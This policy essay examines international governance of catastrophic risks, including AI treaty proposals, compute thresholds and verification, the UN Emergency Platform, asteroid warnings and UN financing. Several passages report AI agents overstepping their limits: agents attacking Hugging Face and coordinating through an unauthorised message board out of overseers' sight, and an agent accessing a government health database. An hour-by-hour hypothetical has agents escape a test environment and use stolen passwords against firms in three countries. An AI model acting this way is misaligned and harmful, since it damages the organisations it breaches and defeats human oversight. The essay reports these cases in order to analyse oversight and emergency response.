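These figures depend on what counts as meaningful verification. If inspectors are required, the ozone treaty still has no real verification after 41 years. A looser definition could include the 2005 health regulations, which let WHO challenge a government that stays silent, and would put the pandemic figure at 36 years. The first definition would change the order of the three cases, but the nuclear and pandemic rules were slow to develop under either. People who want an "IAEA for AI" often have in mind the inspections of the 1990s, which came four decades after the agency's statute.

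### What helped

The ozone negotiators had several advantages. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments knew whom to regulate. Companies also expected to sell substitutes, which gave some of them a reason to support limits that applied to their competitors too. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and pushed for strong international rules. The ozone hole then alarmed voters in countries that disagreed on many other issues.

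Nuclear negotiators had some of the same advantages. Two great powers led the talks. Only a few countries could export reactors or enriched uranium, and in 1992 the main suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition of new sales. There was no true substitute for a nuclear weapon, and North Korea wanted one more than anything other countries offered. But protection from an ally and help with nuclear power made it easier for many other governments to do without one.

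Pandemic negotiators have had the alarm over COVID-19 to spur them, but they have lacked most of the other advantages that the ozone negotiators had. An outbreak can begin in any country, so there is no short list of producers to regulate, and nothing can substitute for honest reporting. COVID-19 also set the United States and China against each other. The incentives often discourage compliance, because governments may be penalised for obeying the health rules, whereas the ozone rules penalise those that stay out. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. Guaranteeing money and open trade to countries that report early might do more for disease surveillance than another legal duty to report.

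Alarm also fades, so it helps to have a procedure for strengthening a treaty ready before the alarm begins. As signed in 1987, the Montreal Protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, but it already contained the adjustment procedure and the trade bans. Governments could therefore act on the new evidence of 1988 within two years. The IAEA had no comparable way to impose wider inspections after Iraq's deception, so it had to ask each state to accept them, and some still have not.

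These cases make weak beginnings look too promising, because many other treaties start weak and stay that way. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and still has no inspections 54 years later. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The lack of verification helped it cheat while other governments, partly because of the treaty, had given up their own weapons. When states can hide a danger as easily as a germ laboratory, reformers should be reluctant to accept a first treaty with no duty to report, no penalty for staying out and no way to tighten the rules by a vote.

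## An AI convention or agency under the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states outside the UN, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it does not address the risk of human extinction. No treaty yet limits how dangerous an AI system a company may build. Several groups have designed such a treaty, and they disagree mainly about how much to settle at the start.

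### The main designs

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, wrote the most complete proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. States would first sign a framework convention containing an objective, some principles and a regular conference of members. They would then negotiate protocols one at a time. The proposal lists nine possible subjects, from access to AI tools to military use, and puts catastrophic risks to public safety first. That protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

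- negligible risk, with no international rules;
- manageable risk, where developers need a licence that meets common standards;
- tolerable risk, where only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system;
- unacceptable risk, where nobody may build it until better safeguards exist.

A council would make the political decisions, advised by a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. Governments would have to let outsiders monitor AI facilities and stop anyone under their control from building a forbidden system. A core group of states could start, but the rules would eventually have to cover every country.

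Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that politicians choose the acceptable level of risk by looking at other dangerous industries. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically want the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Copying that figure for AI would be a mistake, because if 20 AI systems each had that chance a year of causing a global catastrophe, independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 2 per cent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). A limit for each nuclear plant makes sense because the world can survive a damaged reactor, but a limit for AI would have to cover all the systems together. Nobody can yet measure the risk from even one AI system that precisely.

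The best-known alternative is an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA, which checks nuclear material. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in 2023. Each state would declare its large data centres and its biggest training runs. Inspectors would compare these declarations with chip records, visit the sites and report any gaps to a governing board. The board could refer a serious breach to the Security Council, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, could each veto a penalty against themselves.

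In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an approach that would bypass the Council. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards, and members would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. These restrictions resemble the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol. They would put real pressure on a small country, but much less on one whose companies supply the AI that other countries use.

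*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and proposes a new treaty, which would cover AI development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would check the AI model, the developer's security against theft and how it manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

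In 2025 an expert panel working for a council of former General Assembly presidents asked the Assembly to hold a special session on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The panel proposed a global observatory to give early warnings, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The request for a study was sensible because an agency cannot inspect anything until states agree on their obligations.

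### Choosing a computing limit

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed base their limits on training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to create a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and counting chips is easier than measuring capabilities. The proposed limits differ enormously. The last column of this table shows roughly how many chips could reach each limit in a month if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a leading 2023 chip achieves in practice.

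| Training operations | Where the limit appears | Chips needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty by Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, a campaign group; the EU's AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked; a vetoed California bill | 100,000 |

The strictest limits would be the hardest to check. Ten thousand chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, while a single chip fits under a desk. A limit of 10²¹ operations would probably require governments to track almost every advanced chip in the world. A limit of 10²⁵ would be much easier to verify, but it would miss any dangerous system trained with less.

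A fixed limit also allows more capable systems as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a system that once took 10²⁵ operations to build would take about 3 × 10²³ after five years. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the limit at least once a year in Geneva, while Heim and Koessler, who study such thresholds, suggest a review every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's fast procedure took eight months the first time, so a treaty would need to let a technical body change the limit. The EU's AI Act already delegates this power, but governments may be less willing to delegate it to foreign officials.

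The limit on computing power only identifies which models need testing, and Scholefield and colleagues describe the tests as immature. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti adds that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. He wants tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon.

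Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their systems are safe. This requirement could matter more than the computing limit, because the evidence on many advanced systems will be inconclusive while the tests remain poor. Developers would then have to stop building those systems, whereas they could continue if governments had to prove danger.

### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs on the six functions needed to govern a catastrophic risk. The inspection agency column applies if states model the agency closely on the IAEA.

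| Function | Framework convention | Inspection agency | Computing-limit treaty | Former presidents' plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Scientific commission | Agency's technical staff | AI safety institutes | Global observatory |
| Making rules | Conference of members; protocols | Founding treaty; agency standards | Limit in the treaty, revised regularly | Framework convention |
| Verifying | Agency, with access to AI facilities | Declarations and inspectors | Audits of models, security and management | Certification |
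| Enforcing | National licences; dispute body | Security Council, subject to veto | Institutes can pause development | Possible agency |
| Responding | No dedicated body | Help on request | No dedicated body | Early warnings only |
| Paying | Not settled | Compulsory dues from members | Not settled | Not settled |

All four designs are much stronger on preventing accidents than on responding to them. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, governments would need to know within hours who could shut down the affected data centres and networks. An agency that mainly checked declarations would not automatically be able to tell them. States could add an incident-reporting duty to any of the designs, and they could probably agree on that sooner than on inspections.

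### What verification would need

An inspector would have to answer several questions, and the tools for answering them are at very different stages.

- *Where are the chips?* A register could follow each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make such chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. Some governments license exports, but no international register exists, and smugglers have evaded American controls.
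- *What are the chips doing?* Operators keep records of their computing, which they could falsify. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of the training and see whether it led to the next snapshot, much as an auditor checks a sample of receipts. No treaty requires anything like this.
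- *What can the finished system do?* Government institutes and private auditors already test some models before release, mostly with the developer's permission. The EU can demand documents about the largest models sold there and test them itself.
- *Is the company hiding something?* Inspectors would need to interview engineers, see internal test results and hear from whistleblowers in confidence. No international body has a right to any of this.

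Counting chips is the most promising place to start, but the count would have to be very accurate. If the world had ten million advanced chips and 1 per cent were missing from the register, those 100,000 chips could reach the highest limit in the table within a month. The owner would still have to house and power them, so inspectors could also look for unexplained electricity use. Developers might also spread one training run across many small sites, making it harder to find.

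Companies and governments would also worry about spies. A person who checks a training run may learn how to copy it, and a model's weights can fit on a few hard drives. Verification that revealed as little as possible would be easier to accept, which is one attraction of methods like Shavit's. Governments could start by jointly testing verification at a few volunteer data centres before any treaty existed.

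### The nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The best argument for the comparison is that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make, so a few suppliers can control who gets them. Both technologies also have peaceful uses that countries want, which gives states something to trade. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, which borrows from Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, would share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chips for countries that refuse to regulate.

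AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. It has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree much more about its dangers than about those of a nuclear bomb. Digital work is also easier to hide than a uranium plant. Two other differences seem to me the strongest objections to copying nuclear inspections. Stealing an AI model doesn't take it away from its owner, as stealing plutonium does, and the stolen model can be run in a thousand places. The computing needed for a dangerous AI system also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same.

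Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can warn people away from ideas that will not work. Her best example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United States proposal for an international body to control the world's dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make America's lead permanent, and that rivals will distrust any AI plan that does the same. China could easily see a computing limit this way if it froze development while American companies were ahead.

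Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the AI powers have a similar shared interest yet. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson from the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. If a serious AI accident created another such period, a treaty text and tested inspection methods would need to be ready before it ended.

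The review probably makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough detail, and some of these may have been written by people who thought the comparison was not worth the effort.

### Why the UN's advisers stopped short, and what governments say

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It did not recommend an agency at that stage, but said states might need one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. There was a good practical case for waiting, because experts disagreed about the risks and states had written no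 rules for an agency to check.

The risks look more serious now. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel described in September 2026 how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their July attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. On the day the Security Council discussed the subject, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The most advanced systems also come from a handful of companies. But the advisory body set no measure for when its condition is met, so a government that does not want an agency can always say that the time has not come. Governments treated the "auspicious" circumstances required for a Charter review the same way after 1955.

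Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 general debate, up from five four years earlier. Governments no longer lack interest in the subject, but they want different things.

The United States opposes any global regulator. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. That position would rule out every design in the table, at least under the present administration.

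China is friendlier to international institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the clearest case for a system centred on the UN. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with help from Chinese companies and institutes, and it is not a government statement. Its contributors complain that export controls are reducing the scope for cooperation, which suggests that Chinese experts might object to a treaty that let exporting countries withhold chips. China's support for a UN role does not show that it would let inspectors into its laboratories.

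European governments supported the UN's scientific panel, but the EU relies mainly on its own AI Act. President Macron of France told the Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and AI models, and be able to audit the systems it uses. That would increase both the number of AI systems that need checking and the number of people able to check them.

Many developing countries care most about getting access to AI. A treaty that only set limits would offer them little, since few of them have companies that could reach those limits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues therefore include protocols on access to AI and on sharing the profits from it, and argue that countries will more readily promise to share the profits before they arrive. The success of the Montreal Protocol's fund supports the case for offering developing countries benefits as well as limits.

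### Using the bodies that already exist

Reformers could also divide the work among existing organisations. The WHO could deal with AI that helps people design pathogens, the IAEA with AI in nuclear plants, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications, with technical standards. These bodies already have staff, members and legal powers, so reformers would not have to wait for a founding treaty. Using them would also avoid adding to the fragmentation that worried Rhodes and Kemp.

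Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI's risk to human survival. They derive this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible. Lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and it would not give international inspectors the right to enter a data centre. The argument might be more useful in national courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster.

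Existing bodies can govern particular uses of AI well, but they are poorly suited to governing the development of a system that might escape control, because that danger belongs to no single field. Six agencies might each question the same company about the agency's own field, and none would be responsible for deciding whether the company should stop development. A small unit with only that responsibility could start inside an existing organisation. It would still need states to give it a right to information, which is also the hardest part of creating a new agency.

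### The deadline for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed something simpler than an agency. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it, and to back these limits with strong enforcement. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the call with over 50 organisations on 22 September 2025.

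Governments had announced no such agreement as the deadline approached. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. His request suggests that they were not about to agree on enforceable limits. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the new deadline.

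Fifteen months was very little time to reach an agreement with enforcement. The campaign may have made diplomats more familiar with the phrase "red lines", but it gave the United States no new reason to accept such limits. A single narrow ban, such as Amodei's proposal on biological weapons, would have been a fairer test of what governments can agree on in a year.

### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

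Governments have spent much longer discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

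Talks began in 2014. In 2023, members asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the experts could work on the content while leaving open whether it would be binding. Support grew as the text improved. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on it, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 were ready, including 66 members of the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair (United Nations, 2026).

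The members then held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of abusing the consensus rule to block progress. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

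The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. Her assessment is fair, because the members have moved from listing elements to writing a text but, after more than a decade, still have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

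The consensus rule kept Russia and the United States in the negotiations, but it also let either of them block an agreement. If the convention had allowed decisions by two thirds of its members, 86 votes would have been enough, and supporters of binding rules would probably have had them. Some observers now want states to start a new process outside the convention. The General Assembly could start one by majority vote, and in October 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a call for negotiations. States used this route for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

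The Assembly would face the same choice if it opened negotiations on an AI convention. It could tell delegates to seek consensus until a fixed date and then vote, which would give every government a reason to bargain before it lost the power to block an agreement. The United States could not veto that decision, but it could refuse to join the treaty. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, and other countries won them over with money and the threat of lost trade. It would be much harder to win over the United States this way, when so many countries buy their AI from American companies.

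## Standing arrangements for a global emergency

The UN, like the proposed AI treaties, has little ready for the first hours of a disaster. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, agencies and companies together in any global crisis. States dropped it from the Pact for the Future shortly before adopting the Pact. For more than a decade, astronomers and space agencies have had a simpler arrangement for dangerous asteroids, and it worked well when they needed it in early 2025.

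### How the Platform would have worked

Guterres first proposed that the Platform start automatically in any crisis of sufficient scale. His later policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (United Nations, 2023), kept the word "automatically" but left the decision to the Secretary-General. Before deciding, the Secretary-General would consult the General Assembly's president, the governments or regional organisations concerned, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the Security Council's president, but none of them could stop the Platform from starting.

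The Platform was meant for a "complex global shock", an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's population and causes further damage across several sectors. The brief gave COVID-19 and the 2022 rise in living costs as examples, and listed seven kinds of shock that might come next:

- a large climatic or environmental disaster;
- a pandemic with wide secondary effects;
- an accident or attack involving a biological agent;
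- a breakdown in the movement of goods, people or money;
- destructive activity in cyberspace, or a loss of digital connections;
- an event in outer space that damages critical systems on Earth;
- something nobody has foreseen.

An AI system that got out of control would probably fall under the list's entry on cyberspace. The list doesn't name nuclear war, which is odd for a plan meant to cover any global crisis.

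The Secretary-General would weigh how severe the crisis was, how far it had spread, how many sectors it affected and whether existing bodies could cope. The brief set no numerical thresholds for these. Guterres thought numerical criteria could mislead, while some participants in the debate wanted fixed measures to make the decision less political (Hoffman, 2024, *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*).

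Once the Platform started, the Secretary-General would invite willing governments, UN agencies, international banks, companies, researchers and civil society groups to take part. Agencies would lend staff from a list prepared in advance, under agreements they had already signed. Participants would promise specific contributions, such as money, equipment or a change of policy. The Secretary-General would report regularly to the Assembly. The Platform would last for a fixed period, but the Secretary-General could extend it for as long as necessary.

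Guterres had already set up something similar in April 2022, the Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions. The General Assembly welcomed the group the following month. He had not needed permission to create it, so the Platform would mostly have added preparation, with staff, invitations and reporting rules ready before a crisis.

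### How states removed it

The proposal became weaker with nearly every draft of the Pact.

| Text | What the Secretary-General would do |
|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Hold a standing authority to convene an Emergency Platform |
| First draft, January 2024 | Develop procedures and convene a Platform when a shock occurs |
| Second draft, May 2024 | Convene temporary "emergency platforms", a new one for each shock |
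| Third draft, July 2024 | Write procedures with states, including criteria for starting and ending a platform |
| Fourth draft, 27 August 2024 | Present procedures for states to consider |
| Fifth draft, 13 September 2024, and final Pact | Consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities |

Action 54 of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) omits the platform, the trigger, the time limit and the duty to report to the Assembly. It keeps a definition of a complex global shock but adds that an armed conflict does not count as one by itself. It also upholds the Secretary-General's role in convening states and promoting coordination during crises, subject to "national ownership and consent".

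According to Hoffman, the Platform's strongest critics were China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, though none seemed to reject the idea entirely. Western and northern European governments were its most vocal supporters. Some developing countries insisted that the Platform must not override state sovereignty. Hoffman expected the critics to argue that a crisis would count as "global" only once it hurt rich countries, and some wanted whoever caused a shock to pay for the response. Others in the debate thought the Platform would duplicate existing agencies or turn into a permanent emergency.

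Some members of the United States Congress also objected. *UN Move Would 'Sell Our Sovereignty to Globalists,' GOP Lawmakers Warn* (Lewis, 2024) describes a press conference at which House Republicans accused the UN and WHO of trying to govern the United States. The journalist Norbert Häring, who also opposed the plan, wrote that the Republicans specifically rejected letting the Secretary-General declare a global emergency. *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped from the Pact* (Häring, 2024) points out that Germany and Namibia, which led the negotiations, did not mention the deletion of these powers in the letter that accompanied the fifth draft.

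It is therefore hard to tell which governments insisted on the deletion. *Future Pact*, in the newsletter cocotteminute, attributes the deletion to Russia. But Russia tried to amend the Pact from the floor on 22 September, nine days after the Platform had been removed from the text. Russia may have pressed for the deletion privately before then, but so may other governments.

Little has replaced the Platform. The UN's progress tracker, *Action 54(a)*, shows that officials set up an internal task team and prepared a short paper listing existing emergency arrangements, both due by the end of June 2025. They planned to consult member states in the last quarter of that year, but the tracker does not report the outcome. The task team may produce something useful, but it cannot assure governments that anyone will follow its procedures.

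### How the asteroid system works

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured roughly 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. That year the UN's outer-space committee recommended two groups to deal with asteroid threats, and the General Assembly welcomed the plan in December. The International Asteroid Warning Network brings together observatories and space agencies that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group consists of space agencies that would work out how to deflect one. Neither group was created by a treaty or can give orders to a government.

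The two groups agreed in advance on what would make them act.

| Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Above about 10 metres | Any | The network warns governments |
| Above 1% | Above about 50 metres | Within 50 years | Space agencies start planning possible missions |
| Above 10% | Above about 20 metres | Within 20 years | Governments start preparing on the ground |

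A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy much of a city. By 29 January they put the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.3 per cent. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning that day, and the UN's space office passed it to member states. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell to about 0.004 per cent by 24 February.

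The rise and sudden fall did not mean astronomers had made a mistake. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earths long, with every point equally likely. Earth covers a hundredth of the line, so the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If further observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls almost to zero.

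The planning group's decision was less clear, because 2024 YR4 might have been smaller or larger than the group's 50-metre threshold. It decided to keep watching and reconsider in the spring, by which time the danger had passed. The delay mattered little because the possible impact was almost eight years away.

The thresholds worked partly because they required so little. When an asteroid's chance of impact passed 1 per cent, astronomers had to warn people, but nobody had to close an airport or accept an order from the UN. Governments could therefore tolerate frequent false alarms. If the calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that prompt a warning at exactly 1 per cent will miss the Earth.

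Reformers should be careful about copying this system for AI or engineered pathogens, because developers and laboratories can hide what they are doing. The chance of an asteroid impact can also be calculated from well-known physical laws, but no one could calculate a 1.3 per cent chance that an AI system will escape. A trigger for AI would therefore have to depend on events that have already happened.

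### An AI emergency, hour by hour

In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered the computer systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, without permission. Suppose a larger incident begins on a Monday. An American company is testing a group of agents, which escape their test environment, use stolen passwords to rent computers abroad, and disrupt a payments firm in Brazil, a hospital network in Germany and a port in Kenya.

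On the first day, each victim probably thinks it has suffered an ordinary cyberattack and calls its national cyber-response team. EU law requires the German hospitals to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The national teams know one another and share technical clues, but nobody is required to coordinate them. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents, and Brazil could use it to reach US officials. Joining is voluntary, and members don't have to answer questions.

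During the second and third days, the company realises that its own agents are responsible. If it sells the model in Europe, it must report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Brazil and Kenya would depend on the company or the American government choosing to tell them. The United States could also warn China through their new channel for AI incidents. Nobody would have a duty to tell the Secretary-General, who might learn about the incident from the news.

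Over the rest of the week, the Secretary-General could telephone leaders, raise the matter in the Security Council under Article 99, or set up a group like the one of 2022. With the Platform, the UN would also have a list of experts agreed in advance and a standard way to bring cloud companies, cyber agencies and the affected governments together. Kenya would get a meeting with the American company that it might not be able to arrange on its own. The participants would make public promises, and the Secretary-General would tell the Assembly which ones they had kept.

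But the Platform would probably start too late to stop the agents. Damage in three countries is hardly a shock to "a significant proportion" of the world's population, and the Secretary-General would have to consult several people first. By the time the damage had reached dozens of countries, the agents might be running in far more places.

The brief also left technical work to the agencies responsible for each sector, and the Platform would only give them political support. This makes sense for a pandemic, because the WHO has doctors and laboratories, but no UN agency has the job of finding and shutting down runaway AI agents.

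Even after a quick decision, the Platform could not compel anyone to act. It could not make the company hand over its records or a cloud provider switch off the rented computers. It also could not make a government admit that a company on its territory was responsible, let investigators in or pay for the damage. The Security Council could order some of these things, unless the United States vetoed them. The quickest effective orders would come from the governments of the countries where the computers were.

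A useful emergency arrangement for AI would therefore begin with those governments and use clear triggers, as the asteroid system does. For example, a government could require developers to notify it within six hours if their agents had entered systems in two or more countries without permission, copied themselves to computers the developers did not control, or carried on after an order to stop. The government would then have to warn every other government through the UN directory. Each country could also name an official with legal power to order a shutdown at any hour. Some false alarms would embarrass companies, but they would do much less harm than a missed escape.

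### Whether emergency powers invite overreach

The Platform proposed in the policy brief could only invite people to a meeting and ask them to make promises. The brief required respect for each state's sovereignty and gave each state the main responsibility for people on its own territory. Häring described the Platform as a plan to let the Secretary-General declare a global state of emergency at will. That makes it sound as if the brief proposed powers like those a government may use in a national emergency, such as imposing curfews or seizing property, which it did not.

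The objection is stronger when applied to who would control the Platform. The Secretary-General would decide when it started, which companies took part and how long it lasted. The time limit would have been weak, because the Secretary-General could extend it without a vote. American law has had a similar limit since the 1970s. A national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A company that helped to manage a crisis might also gain influence over the rules that followed. The Assembly could have dealt with much of this by limiting each activation to 90 days and requiring an Assembly vote to extend it.

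Defenders of the Platform can reply that removing it did not reduce the Secretary-General's power. Guterres created the 2022 group without agreed procedures, and his successor can do the same. States deleted the criteria for starting and ending a platform, along with the duty to report, but did not limit the informal power these rules would have governed. Anyone worried about overreach should probably have wanted stricter procedures. However, an agreed procedure would have given each platform more authority than a group the Secretary-General created on his own initiative, and might have encouraged more activations. That risk seems acceptable for a body that can only convene people.

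The Platform would be harder to accept if it could order a data centre to close, which is the power it would most need in an AI emergency. A false alarm could then cut off hospitals and banks, and a dishonest official could use the power against a rival country or company. States have not given the Secretary-General this power and show no sign of doing so. They could more safely keep shutdown powers in national law, where courts can review them, and agree internationally only on when to use them and whom to tell.

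## How the UN is financed and what the budget crisis does to reform

The UN cannot tax or borrow from banks, so it can spend only what governments give it. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse", mainly because the United States had stopped paying its dues. The UN got through the year by making large cuts and receiving some late payments. The shortage has pushed governments to accept savings they had avoided for years. It has also given the United States, as the largest contributor, leverage over reform that the Charter does not give it.

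### Where the money comes from

*Assessed contributions* are the dues that every member must pay. They fund a peacekeeping budget and a separate regular budget, which pays for the secretariat and its programmes and was $3.45 billion in 2026. The General Assembly sets each country's share of the regular budget every three years. It starts from national income, then gives discounts to countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person. No country pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent.

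The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, China 20 per cent and Japan 6.9 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The American share of the peacekeeping budget is 26.15 per cent, but a 1994 US law caps its payments at 25 per cent. Its peacekeeping debt therefore grows even in years when it pays the full 25 per cent.

Governments also make voluntary contributions, which supply nearly three quarters of the UN's money, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Donors increasingly earmark these contributions for particular projects. Earmarking suits work with visible results, such as a vaccination campaign, but is a poor way to fund work on catastrophic risks. A warning system or an inspection succeeds when no disaster happens, and every country benefits whether or not it paid.

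### One country's debt

The UN's budget chief gave the General Assembly's budget committee a list of the member states that owed mandatory contributions as of 30 September 2025 (United Nations, *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*, 2025).

| Member | Owed to regular budget ($ million) | Owed for peacekeeping ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,500 | 2,360 |
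| China | 192 | 685 |
| Russia | 72 | 199 |
| Venezuela | 38 | 94 |
| All others | 73 | 397 |

China paid the rest of its regular dues that October. The United States paid nothing in 2025, and the UN ended the year with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid regular dues, about twice as much as a year earlier.

In 2026 the United States paid about $160 million in February and another $725 million in September. The total, about $885 million, exceeded its regular dues of $767 million for the year but left most of its old debt unpaid. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 30 September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget, and that its peacekeeping debt had grown to $2.95 billion. In October India complained to the budget committee that one member owed over 90 per cent of the regular budget arrears, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN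 dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

Venezuela has lost its General Assembly vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter, which applies to members that are two full years behind on their dues. The United States may be close to losing its vote too, since it owes about $4.3 billion in total, roughly two years of its dues at present rates. The UN's official count could differ because it leaves out bills that are not yet overdue.

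The penalty would not affect the American veto in the Security Council. Other governments might also avoid applying it, as they did when the Soviet Union reached the limit in 1964.

### How unpaid dues became a crisis

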